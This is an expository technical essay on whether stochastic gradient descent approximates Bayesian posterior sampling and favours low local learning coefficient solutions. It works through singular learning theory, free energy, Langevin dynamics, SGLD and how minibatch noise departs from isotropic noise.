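# Does stochastic gradient descent sample from the Bayesian posterior, and does it prefer low-RLCT regions?

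## What is being asked: posteriors, SGD and the RLCT

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian inference in models with redundant parameters, including neural networks. Sumio Watanabe has developed much of it since the end of the 1990s. Its best-known result is that when many parameter settings fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner concentrates on the most degenerate ones as data accumulate. These are the settings surrounded by the largest volume of other settings that fit almost as well. This volume also determines how well the learner predicts new data.

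Exact Bayesian inference in a large neural network takes far too much computation, and practitioners train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead. SGD starts from random parameters and repeatedly takes a short step in the direction that reduces the error on a few training examples. The theory therefore applies to trained networks only to the extent that SGD ends up where a Bayesian learner would, or at least has a similar bias. The similarity can take several forms, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

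### The loss, the posterior and the SGD update

A network with d adjustable weights, written together as w, assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to each possible output y for an input x. Its training loss on n examples is the average negative log-probability of the correct outputs:

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

Squared error and cross-entropy, the two most common training objectives, have this form. L(w), without the subscript, is the expected loss on fresh data from the same source.

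A Bayesian learner begins with a prior φ(w), a probability density that expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The data then reweight the prior to give the posterior:

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w))

The posterior is a distribution over networks. The learner predicts by averaging the networks' predictions, weighted by their posterior density. A tempered posterior multiplies n Lₙ(w) by an inverse temperature β. A β above 1 concentrates the distribution on networks with lower loss, and a β below 1 spreads it back towards the prior.

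SGD produces a path through the weights. At step t it draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient ĝ of the loss on that batch, and updates

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ĝ(wₜ)

where η is the learning rate. The batch gradient equals the gradient of the full training loss plus a random error, whose size and direction depend on the batch and on the current weights. No prior appears in the update. Something like one can enter through the distribution of starting weights, or through weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that does the work of a Gaussian prior. The two procedures also run on different clocks: Bayesian theory follows the posterior as n grows, whereas SGD takes more and more steps on a dataset of fixed size.

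### Singular models and the volume law

Classical statistics analyses the posterior by assuming that the expected loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, calls a problem regular if a single parameter minimises the expected loss and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite there, and singular otherwise. In the regular case, the posterior tends to a Gaussian around the minimum, and the number of parameters d measures the model's complexity.

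Neural networks fail both conditions. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into one such unit and halving the weights out of it therefore does not change the network's output, so the network's optimal weights form at least a curve. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proved that the Hessian of the expected loss has a direction of zero curvature at every optimal parameter of a ReLU network, if the data come from a nontrivial network of the same form. The classical approximation to the posterior divides by the determinant of the Hessian, which is zero here.

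What replaces curvature is a law for volumes. Choose a minimum w₀ of the expected loss and write K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) for the excess loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near w₀ whose excess loss is below ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of w₀, a name from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023). The positive integer m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby weights remain almost as good even under a strict tolerance. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as about the number of extra bits needed to specify the set of acceptable weights when an already small tolerance is halved. In a regular model, λ equals d/2 and m equals 1.

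The real log canonical threshold (RLCT) of a model is the smallest LLC among its optimal parameters, which can have different LLCs. For example, if K(w₁, w₂) = w₁²w₂⁴, the optimal parameters are the points on the two coordinate axes, where K is zero. Near a point such as (0, 1), K behaves like w₁², so the LLC there is 1/2. Near (1, 0), K behaves like w₂⁴, so the LLC there is 1/4, as it is at the origin. The RLCT of the whole model is therefore 1/4.

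The multiplicity matters less, but it still has an effect. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, works out the case K(a, b) = a²b² on the square from −1 to 1, where the zero set is again a pair of crossing lines, λ is 1/2 and m is 2. The region where K is below ε = 0.0001 has an area of about 0.22 out of a total of 4, compared with 0.0003 for the regular bowl a² + b².

For an analytic loss, λ can be computed by changing coordinates. Hironaka's theorem guarantees coordinates u in which the excess loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the prior volume gains a factor |u₁^h₁ ⋯ u_d^h_d|. Watanabe's RLCT, λ, is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and all charts, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one chart that attain this minimum. These coordinates are hard to find in high dimensions, so for most networks researchers estimate the LLC by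 sampling near the trained weights.

The reduction from d/2 can be large. Murfet and colleagues estimated the RLCT of a ReLU network with 21 parameters for three target functions of increasing complexity. They got 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56, whereas a regular model with 21 parameters would have an RLCT of 10.5. For the most complex target, an estimate based only on the number of smooth directions along which the optimal weights can vary would have been 8.

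### Two minima with equal loss

A model with one weight can show how a lower LLC affects a posterior. Suppose the loss has two equally deep minima, far apart. Near the first, K(w) = w², and near the second, K(w) = w⁴, with w measured from the minimum in each case. The interval where w² < ε has length 2ε^(1/2), and the interval where w⁴ < ε has length 2ε^(1/4). The LLCs are the exponents of ε, 1/2 and 1/4.

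Now give both minima the same prior density, and use the expected loss in place of the loss on a particular sample. The posterior mass at each minimum is then proportional to the integral of exp(−nK(w)):

| | Quadratic minimum, K = w² | Quartic minimum, K = w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Integral of exp(−nK) | 1.77 n^(−1/2) | 1.81 n^(−1/4) |
| Value at n = 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.181 |

The two minima fit equally well, but the posterior puts more probability near the quartic one. The odds in its favour grow slowly, as n^(1/4), where n is the number of examples. They are about two to one at n = 16, ten to one at 10,000 and a hundred to one at 100 million.

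### The free energy and the posterior odds

Watanabe's free energy formula extends this arithmetic to singularities of any shape. The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the log of its posterior mass before normalisation:

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)) dw

If w₀ is the best parameter in the region, and at least as degenerate as any equally good parameter near it, then for large n

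Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Oₚ(1)

where Oₚ(1) denotes a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The middle terms come straight from the volume law. Weights contribute to the integral only if nK(w) is no more than about 1, since exp(−nK) is tiny elsewhere. Those weights fill a volume V(1/n), which is n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) up to a constant, and minus the log of this volume gives the terms in λ and m. The difficult part of the theorem is to show that the randomness of the sample disturbs only the remainder.

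The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−Fₙ), so the odds between region 1 and region 2 are exp(F₂ − F₁). Substituting the formula gives

P₁/P₂ ≈ C · exp(n(L₂ − L₁)) · n^(λ₂ − λ₁) · (log n)^(m₁ − m₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the two best parameters on the sample, and C collects the bounded terms. With equal losses and multiplicities, and LLCs of 1/4 and 1/2, this is the n^(1/4) of the example, with C equal to 1.02.

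Loss enters the odds exponentially and the LLC only as a power of n. At n = 10,000, the quadratic minimum would become as probable as the quartic one if its loss were just 0.00023 lower per example. A low LLC can outweigh a worse fit when data are scarce, but any fixed difference in loss eventually outweighs the LLC as n grows. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a small network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions. Its weights settle into regular polygons. The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.0687; the hexagon fits better, with a loss of 0.0482, but has an LLC of 8.5. The free energy formula predicted the change from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and Chen and colleagues found it between 600 and 700 when they sampled the posterior.

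The formula rests on assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for real networks:

- *An analytic loss.* Near every point the expected loss must equal a convergent power series. ReLU networks break this condition. Murfet and colleagues obtained nearly the same RLCT estimates from a smooth substitute for the ReLU, which suggests that the breach does little harm in small networks.
- *Large n.* The constant C can dominate at realistic sample sizes. Replace w² in the example by 0.0001w², a very shallow quadratic valley. Its LLC is still 1/2, yet at n = 10,000 the posterior now favours it over the quartic minimum by ten to one, and the quartic minimum does not catch up until n is around 90 million.
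- *Relatively finite variance.* The second moment of the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameter and any other must stay below a constant multiple of K. This holds automatically if the truth is realizable, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the data source exactly. It can also hold without realizability, and Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) gives a way to compute the free energy to leading order that covers unrealizable singular cases. In general, though, the condition fails when a problem is both unrealizable and singular, and the free energy then behaves differently. For real data, Lau and colleagues call it unclear how reasonable the assumption is.

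The variance condition also requires all the optimal parameters in a region to compute the same function. Two regions that compute different functions need separate free energies, and their losses on a sample will differ by chance even if their expected losses are identical. This difference is of order 1/√n per example. At n = 10,000 it is roughly 0.01, far more than the 0.00023 that cancels the quartic minimum's advantage. The LLC therefore determines which region the posterior favors only when the regions' solutions fit the actual sample equally or almost equally well.

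A companion result links the LLC to prediction. Under realizability, the Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds the unavoidable error by λ/n to leading order, where λ is the RLCT. A Bayesian would therefore want to concentrate on degenerate solutions, which have lower λ.

### Why the theorem leaves SGD open

The free energy formula describes an integral over the whole parameter space, so a region's posterior mass depends on its volume, whether or not any path leads to it. SGD follows one path, and where it ends up depends on where it started and on the loss landscape in between.

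The polynomial K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ illustrates the difference. It has a quadratic minimum at −1, a quartic minimum at 1 and a barrier between them at −1/3. Under a uniform prior from −2 to 2, the posterior odds at n = 10,000 are about 29 to one in favour of the quartic minimum. Gradient descent with tiny steps and no noise reaches the minimum on whichever side of the barrier it starts. If its starting points are drawn uniformly from the same interval, it reaches the quartic minimum 58% of the time, at any n. Extending the interval down to −3 lowers that figure to 47%, while the posterior odds stay at about 29 to one. Minibatch noise could carry a run across the barrier, and the dispute over SGD is largely about whether that noise distributes runs as the posterior would.

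The prediction result also does not automatically apply to SGD, because the λ/n law describes an average over the posterior and SGD produces a single network. For a single best-fitting parameter, the leading term is C′/n, where C′ is generally larger than λ in singular models. Murfet and colleagues saw a gap of this kind in small networks trained by full-batch gradient descent. In one architecture, the error fell as about 5.3/n for the trained network and 3.1/n after they averaged over posterior samples of the last two layers. In a deeper architecture with a linear output block, the gap was smaller, with constants of 1.4 and 1.3.

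Researchers in the field acknowledge that the link between SGD and the Bayesian posterior has not been established. Murfet and colleagues put "SGD vs the posterior" first in their list of important open problems. They cited earlier work suggesting that minibatch SGD "may be governed by SDEs that have the posterior distribution as its stationary distribution". (SDEs, or stochastic differential equations, describe continuous motion under random forces; a stationary distribution is one that further steps leave unchanged.) The journal version of *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good*, by Wei, Murfet and colleagues, kept this entry in 2022. In 2023, Lau and colleagues wrote that the LLC's role in what a network tends to learn is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspected it extends to SGD. In September 2026, Levine still considered the link a central open question, since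 Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning and gradient descent is not Bayesian.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, points out another mismatch. Singular learning theory relates large-sample behaviour to the shape of the expected loss, but SGD runs on the loss of one fixed sample and is naturally studied in the limit of a small learning rate. The two losses can have different zero sets with different singularities, and Larsson leaves the rigorous connection between them as an open problem.

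Much applied work does not need an answer to this question. For example, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) defines a posterior restricted to a neighbourhood of the trained weights and studies the network by sampling from it. Such a posterior is a valid way to measure the geometry around a trained network, but it does not explain why SGD reached that neighbourhood.

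### Four claims about SGD

"SGD is approximately Bayesian" can stand for at least four different claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution claim | The long-run distribution of SGD over parameters is a posterior, perhaps tempered | The mathematics of minibatch noise; long runs on losses whose posterior is known |
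| Function claim | SGD finds each input-output function about as often as the posterior does | Counts of the functions that many separately trained networks compute, set against posterior probabilities |
| Preference claim | Among solutions of equal loss, SGD favours those with lower LLC | Theorems and simulations where the LLCs are known; experiments that hold the loss fixed |
| Sequence claim | SGD passes through solutions in the order in which the posterior would as data grow | Loss and LLC tracked through training, set against changes in a sampled posterior |

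The distribution claim is the most ambitious. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives a recent version, in which SGD approximates a random process whose equilibrium is a tempered posterior. This version assumes small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and a gradient noise covariance (the matrix that gives the size and direction of the error in a minibatch gradient) that varies slowly across parameter space. If SGD did reach the untempered posterior, the function claim would follow, because the posterior probability of a function is the total mass of the weights that compute it. It doesn't follow from a tempered posterior, because tempering changes the odds between functions. Suppose the quadratic and quartic minima stand for two different functions that fit the sample equally well, and SGD samples perfectly at a temperature of 625,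 which has the same effect as cutting n from 10,000 to 16. SGD would then find the quartic function twice as often as the quadratic one, while the untempered posterior odds are ten to one.

The distribution claim also does not imply the preference claim at every sample size. For the shallow valley 0.0001w², a perfect posterior sampler with 10,000 examples would spend most of its time at the minimum with the higher LLC.

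The function claim can be true even if the distribution claim is false. A training method that always stops at the exact bottom of a valley, and ends in the quartic valley in ten runs out of eleven, would produce the functions in the right proportions. But its distribution over weights would be two spikes, while the posterior is smooth around each minimum. A mathematical refutation of the distribution claim therefore doesn't refute the function claim, because SGD noise may have the wrong shape for sampling weights and still lead to roughly the right mix of functions.

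A method that chose the quartic minimum in 60% of runs would satisfy the claim that it prefers low LLC, as would one that chose it in 99.9%, but neither reproduces odds of ten to one. The preference can also operate without affecting the function. If every zero of w₁²w₂⁴ represents the same function, a process that drifts from the axis with LLC 1/2 to the axis with LLC 1/4 changes the weights but not the outputs, so counting functions would never reveal the preference. *Patterning* (2026) uses the LLC to determine which algorithm the posterior favours among equal-loss alternatives; applying that to trained networks also requires the preference claim. Larsson thinks there is "little reason to expect", before looking at the evidence, that methods like SGD should prefer singular solutions, but adds that evidence that they do is growing.

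The sequence claim compares solutions with different losses, so it is logically separate from the preference claim. A run could move from simple, poorly fitting solutions to complex, well-fitting ones, as a posterior does with more data, and then pick at random among the equally good final solutions. Another method might go directly to zero loss and only then drift to the most degenerate solution available. A graph in which the LLC rises while the loss falls supports only the sequence claim.

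Chen and colleagues proposed a one-way form of it, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which each sudden transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior between the same two solutions. In their six-input network, every SGD transition they catalogued lowered the loss and raised the estimated LLC. They found likely posterior counterparts for all but two of these transitions, and for those two the analysis was inconclusive. The converse failed in this network, because the posterior's clearest transition, from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared in their SGD runs. They suggest that it may occur with only a low probability per step. They write that the two kinds of transition need not be related, since high barriers or distance can keep SGD from reaching a region to which the posterior has already moved. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*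 (2026) similarly describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to the stages seen in SGD training.

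## Conditions under which SGD and Langevin sampling coincide

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with added random noise. Mathematicians fully understand its long-run distribution, which is a posterior if the noise has the right strength. Most arguments that SGD is approximately Bayesian treat the error in a minibatch gradient as a substitute for this noise, so they depend on how similar the two kinds of noise are.

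### Langevin dynamics and its stationary distribution

Write U(w) = Lₙ(w) − (1/n) log φ(w) for the training loss with the prior included as a penalty. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−nU(w)). In continuous time, Langevin dynamics follows the stochastic differential equation

dw = −∇U(w) dt + √(2T) dW

The first term moves the weights downhill. In the second term, W is Brownian motion, which adds independent Gaussian increments of variance dt in every direction. The temperature T scales these increments.

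Imagine a very large number of independent runs, and let p(w, t) be their density over the weights at time t. The Fokker-Planck equation gives its rate of change:

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇U + T∇p)

The term p∇U comes from runs sliding downhill, and T∇p comes from runs diffusing out of crowded areas into emptier ones. The density stops changing if the two flows cancel at every point, so that T∇p = −p∇U. Dividing by pT gives ∇ log p = −∇U/T, and therefore

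p(w) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T)

At T = 1/n, this distribution is exactly the posterior. Its formula has no term for the starting point or the barriers between regions, but both affect how long a run takes to reach the distribution.

At other temperatures, the prior changes along with the loss. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) gives the case with weight decay, where a penalty of (γ/2)‖w‖² leads to a stationary distribution with a Gaussian prior of variance T/γ. Doubling the temperature without changing the weight decay therefore doubles the prior variance. For a network trained on 60,000 examples with a weight decay of 0.0005, the posterior temperature corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 0.18 per weight.

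In regression, the "correct" temperature is partly a modelling choice. For mean squared error at temperature T, Göring and colleagues' stationary distribution is the exact posterior of a model whose outputs have Gaussian noise of variance nT/2, so any temperature is correct for some assumed noise level. Classification with cross-entropy has no noise level to adjust, so a temperature other than 1/n gives a tempered posterior.

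### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

A computer has to take finite steps, and on large datasets it has to estimate the gradient from batches. Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed a sampler that does both in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2011). With ĝ now denoting the minibatch gradient of U, the SGLD update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ĝ(wₜ) + √(2ηₜ/n) ξₜ

where ξₜ is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Without the last term this is SGD. The algorithm also serves as the usual tool for estimating LLCs.

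Each step has two sources of randomness, minibatch error and injected noise. If a single example's gradient has variance c in some direction, a batch of B examples adds a variance of η²c/B to the step, while the injected noise adds 2η/n. The ratio of the first to the second is ηnc/(2B), which goes to zero with η. A decaying step size therefore removes the effect of the minibatch error, as well as the error from taking finite steps. Welling and Teh's schedule shrinks the steps slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so a run can still travel any distance, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The samples are then exact in the limit, but the sampler explores more and more slowly.

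With a constant step size, the extra variance from minibatching remains. If the minibatch error has the same variance c in every direction, SGLD runs at a temperature of about 1/n + ηc/(2B) instead of 1/n. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, likewise found that constant-step SGLD generally overestimates the spread of the posterior. Some theoretical work, such as that of Göring and colleagues, avoids the problem by defining SGLD with the full dataset at every step, which leaves only the error from the step size.

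### From minibatch error to a temperature

The argument for SGD drops the injected noise and asks whether the minibatch error can do its job. Write e for the random error in the batch gradient, so that ĝ(w) = ∇U(w) + e. It averages to zero over random batches. If C(w) is the covariance matrix of the gradients of individual examples, then the covariance of e is C(w)/B. (This assumes sampling with replacement; otherwise the error is slightly smaller.)

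The next step is to treat e as Gaussian, which the central limit theorem justifies for large batches. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, checked this for one randomly chosen output weight of a small network just after initialisation. Across individual images, its gradient had a distribution with two peaks. Averaged over batches of 30, the distribution had one peak and only a slight skew. The SGD update is then

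wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇U(wₜ) + η√(C(wₜ)/B) ξₜ

Now count each update as a time interval of length η. For small η, the path approximates a solution of

dw = −∇U(w) dt + √(ηC(w)/B) dW

because over an interval η this equation produces a noise variance of η × ηC/B, the same as the update. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2016), in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, scale time in this way.

Finally, suppose that the noise is isotropic and constant, so that C(w) is c times the identity matrix at every w. The equation is then Langevin dynamics with 2T = ηc/B, and SGD has the temperature

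T = ηc/(2B)

A larger learning rate raises the temperature and a larger batch lowers it. To sample the posterior on n examples, SGD needs T = 1/n, which means η = 2B/(nc).

For example, with one weight, a batch size of 32, 60,000 training examples and c = 1, the required learning rate is 64/60,000, or about 0.00107. At this learning rate, the minibatch error in SGLD would be as large as the injected noise, and SGLD would run at twice the posterior temperature.

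A learning rate of 0.1 would give plain SGD a temperature of 1/640. If the loss is w²/2, the SGD iterates then scatter around the minimum with a standard deviation of about 0.04, ten times that of the posterior. The high temperature also weakens any preference for degenerate solutions. For the previous section's quadratic (w²) and quartic (w⁴) minima, a sampler at the posterior temperature for 60,000 examples favours the quartic one by about 16 to one. At a temperature of 1/640 the odds fall to about five to one, the same as for a posterior based on 640 examples.

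Momentum, which adds a decaying average of past gradients to each step, raises the temperature further. Smith and Le account for this by dividing the learning rate by 1 − m, where m is the momentum coefficient. At the common value m = 0.9, the learning rate in the example would have to fall to about 0.0001.

### SGD around a quadratic minimum

Mandt and colleagues asked what happens when the noise is not isotropic, and how close SGD can then come to a posterior. They kept the Gaussian noise, the constant covariance C and the continuous-time approximation. They also assumed that the loss near the minimum is quadratic, U(w) = ½wᵀAw, with a positive definite Hessian A. Under these assumptions, SGD is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which is Brownian motion with a pull towards the centre proportional to the distance from it. Its stationary distribution is a Gaussian whose covariance Σ solves

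AΣ + ΣA = (η/B) C

The posterior is also Gaussian here, with covariance A⁻¹/n. In one dimension, with A = a and C = c, the equation gives Σ = ηc/(2Ba) = T/a, so some learning rate always makes the two distributions match. In higher dimensions, Σ depends on the shape of both the noise and the loss, and a single learning rate usually cannot match the posterior's variance in every direction.

Mandt and colleagues therefore looked for the learning rate that minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior, a measure of mismatch that is zero only for identical distributions. Apart from constants and an overall factor of ½, the divergence is

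(ηn/2B) Tr(C) − d log(η/B)

where Tr(C) is the sum of the noise variances over all d directions. The first term penalises SGD for straying into regions of high loss, and the second penalises it for covering too small a volume. Setting the derivative to zero gives

η* = 2Bd / (n Tr(C))

This is the earlier formula with c replaced by the average noise variance per direction. At this learning rate, SGD's average excess loss equals the posterior's, d/(2n), but its spread in individual directions can still differ from the posterior's.

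The mismatch appears even in the textbook case, where the model is regular and contains the true data source. Then C equals A at the optimum, and the equation for Σ gives Σ = (η/2B)I. SGD therefore spreads equally in all directions, whereas the posterior spreads more widely in directions of lower curvature. If two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.01, then at the best learning rate SGD's standard deviation is 1.4 times too large in the steep direction and seven times too small in the shallow one. The mismatch grows without limit as the shallow curvature approaches zero.

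Preconditioning can correct the shape. A preconditioner is a matrix H that multiplies the gradient in place of the scalar learning rate, and Mandt and colleagues proved that the best choice is

H = (2B/n) C⁻¹

With this H, SGD samples the exact posterior under the paper's assumptions. In the Fokker-Planck equation, the drift becomes −H∇U and the noise covariance becomes HCH/B = (2/n)H. The probability flow is therefore −H(p∇U + ∇p/n), which is zero when p is the posterior. This calculation requires C to be constant, but the loss need not be quadratic.

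The full matrix C has d² entries, far too many for a large network. Popular adaptive methods such as AdaGrad rescale each weight separately, by the square root of its gradient variance, so they do not apply this correction.

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory with linear regression on wine ratings (4,898 examples, 11 features) and protein structure (45,730 examples, 8 features), and with logistic regression on skin segmentation (245,057 examples, 3 features). The batch size was 100 for the first two and 10,000 for the third. They estimated these KL divergences from the posterior:

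| Method | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, best scalar learning rate | 18.7 | 1000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| SGLD, largest stable constant step | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |

The spread of the SGD iterates agreed well with the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck prediction, so the process described SGD well in these models. However, ordinary SGD was a poor sampler on two of the three datasets, even with its learning rate tuned for sampling. Full preconditioning made it better than constant-step SGLD on all three. The wine data also showed that the conditions can conflict. A smaller dataset has a wider posterior, which requires a larger learning rate, so the error from finite steps was more noticeable there.

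These models each have a single minimum and at most a dozen or so parameters. The theory also assumes that A is positive definite, which excludes singular minima because they have degenerate directions. It therefore supports a local version of the distribution claim for regular models, but does not address whether SGD prefers a low LLC.

### The noise scale and the evidence of a minimum

Smith and Le extended the comparison to the choice between minima. They work with the summed loss nU, for which the posterior has temperature 1, and define the noise scale of SGD as

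g = η(n/B − 1) ≈ ηn/B

If the noise covariance were constant and isotropic, SGD would sample at temperature gc/2, so it would sample from the posterior when g = 2/c.

A sampler at temperature 1 visits each minimum in proportion to the integral of exp(−nU) over its basin, which Smith and Le call the evidence in favour of that minimum. This is the exponential of minus the free energy of the basin. They approximate it with the Hessian eigenvalues hᵢ of nU and a weight-decay coefficient κ:

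evidence ≈ exp(−nU(w₀) − ½ Σ log(hᵢ/κ))

Deep minima and broad minima both have high Bayesian evidence. Smith and Le proposed that minibatch noise drives SGD towards minima with high evidence. They acknowledged that this noise is neither isotropic nor constant, and relied on earlier experiments in which small batches led SGD to flatter minima.

Their main experiment used a network with 800 hidden units, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. With the learning rate η fixed, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size B. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. When they varied the training set size n, it also grew in proportion to n once n exceeded about 20,000. Test accuracy thus seems to depend on η and B largely through ηn/B. The proportionality to n implies that the best temperature falls as 1/n, as the posterior's does. But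 it doesn't determine the constant, so the best temperature could be many times that of the posterior. Any account in which ηn/B controls the useful amount of noise would predict the same scaling, whether or not SGD samples minima by their evidence.

Smith and Le's approximation to the evidence also measures flatness rather than the LLC. Suppose the quadratic and quartic minima each have a standard Gaussian prior centred on them, and n is 10,000. At the quartic minimum, the only curvature comes from the prior, so hᵢ equals κ and the approximation applies no penalty for that direction. It therefore favours the quartic minimum by 141 to one, while the exact integrals favour it by about ten to one. Even if SGD selected minima by this Hessian formula, it would not reproduce the posterior's preference among singular solutions.

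### Deriving SGD from a Bayesian rule

Khan and Rue, in *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021), start from Bayesian inference and derive many optimisers, including SGD, as approximations to one update. Levine cites their result as a sign that SGD and Bayesian learning are closer than they appear.

The derivation begins with the fact that, among all distributions q over the weights, the posterior is the one that minimises

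E_q[nU(w)] − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of its spread. Khan and Rue's rule restricts q to a convenient family and improves it by natural-gradient steps, which measure the length of a step by how much the distribution changes. To obtain gradient descent, let q be a Gaussian with mean m and a fixed covariance equal to the identity. The entropy is then constant, the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient with respect to m, and a step of size ρ gives

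m ← m − ρ ∇ₘ E_q[nU(w)]

Replacing the average of the gradient over q with its value at the centre of q gives m ← m − ρn∇U(m), which is gradient descent with learning rate ρn. Estimating the gradient from a batch turns this into SGD.

The iterates in this derivation are successive means of an approximating distribution. A posterior sample would be a random draw from around the mean, which SGD does not make. The argument applies equally to full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise and can settle at a single point. It therefore does not constrain how SGD's iterates scatter, and cannot show that they are distributed according to the posterior.

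The last approximation also discards information about volume. If q has a standard deviation of 0.1, its average loss is 0.01 when centred on the minimum of w² and 0.0003 when centred on the minimum of w⁴, so the original objective favours the quartic minimum. Replacing the average with the value at the centre gives a loss of zero for both minima.

### Confinement, waiting time and the order of limits

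The formula exp(−U/T) describes a probability distribution only if its integral over all weights is finite. In a ReLU network without weight decay, the integral is infinite because the rescaling of units described earlier can continue forever without changing the loss. With cross-entropy, once a network classifies every training example correctly, enlarging its final layer usually lowers the loss further, so no finite weights minimize the loss. In both cases, the noisy process has no stationary distribution. Weight decay or a bounded parameter space solves the problem.

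A process that has a stationary distribution can still take too long to reach it. Near a quadratic minimum with curvature a, the influence of SGD's starting point fades after roughly 1/(ηa) steps. At the posterior learning rate of 2B/(nc), this is c/(2a) passes through the data, regardless of batch size. With c = 1, a direction of curvature 1 takes half a pass, but one of curvature 0.0001 takes 5,000 passes. Degenerate minima are also slow. With 60,000 examples and c = 1, the minimum of w² takes a quarter of a pass, while that of w⁴ takes at least 40 passes. Mandt and colleagues argue that even under favourable assumptions, no sampler that relies only on stochastic gradients can produce more than one independent posterior sample per pass.

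Moving between minima can take far longer. The typical time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. At the posterior temperature for 60,000 examples, a barrier of only 0.001 in the average loss multiplies the waiting time by about exp(60), or 10²⁶. At a temperature of 1/640, the factor is about two. Higher temperatures help SGD move between minima, but they also change the distribution it would eventually reach.

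For this reason, the order in which the zero-noise and infinite-time limits are taken can matter. If a Langevin process on the two-basin loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ from the previous section first runs for an infinite time and the temperature then falls to zero, all the probability ends up at the quartic minimum. If the temperature is zero from the start, the process is gradient flow, and the number of runs that end at that minimum depends only on their starting points. A theory of the posterior at low temperature therefore does not necessarily describe training with little noise.

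In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer network that learns to copy the preceding token using attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different positions in a text. They calculated the most probable attention pattern under the posterior and compared it with SGLD samples and with networks trained by Adam, a common adaptive variant of SGD. The predictions matched both closely as the amount of data grew. Because gradient descent can stop in local minima, they trained several networks for each dataset size and reported the ones that reached the global minimum. Every run reached it with softmax attention, the standard kind. For a simplified linear version, the agreement shows that the theory locates the best solution correctly, but not how often training finds it. SGLD would not need this selection if it had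 enough time to move between basins.

The injected noise in SGLD has the right shape for posterior sampling by design. In SGD, the data and the model determine the noise, and real networks often violate the first two conditions below.

| Condition | SGLD | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, constant noise | Holds increasingly well as the step shrinks and injected noise dominates | Requires C(w) = c × identity at every w, or a constant C and a preconditioner proportional to C⁻¹ |
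| Small steps | The step can shrink towards zero without changing the target | The step also sets the temperature, so the batch must shrink with it |
| Confining loss or prior | Requires exp(−U/T) to have a finite integral | The same |
| Time to equilibrate | Long enough to relax in flat directions and cross barriers | The same |
| Correct temperature | The user sets it to 1/n through the injected noise | Requires η = 2B/(nc), multiplied by 1 − m with momentum |

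## How minibatch noise departs from Langevin noise

In a neural network, minibatch noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, and it changes as the weights move. It is also related to the curvature of the loss, because the same examples produce both. Near a minimum, the covariance of single-example gradients, C, is often roughly proportional to the Hessian, A.

### Why the noise follows the curvature

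For a model that outputs probabilities, the link follows from the fact that they add up to one. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives it by differentiating the equation ∫ p(y | x, w) dy = 1 twice with respect to the weights. With ℓ = −log p(y | x, w), this gives the Fisher identity:

E[∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ] = E[∇²ℓ]

The average is over outputs generated by the model. The left side is the covariance of the gradients, and the right side is the Hessian. If the model's predictions match the real distribution of outputs, real data can replace the generated outputs, and C equals A. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) points out that, for the expected loss, this equality is exact at the true parameter.

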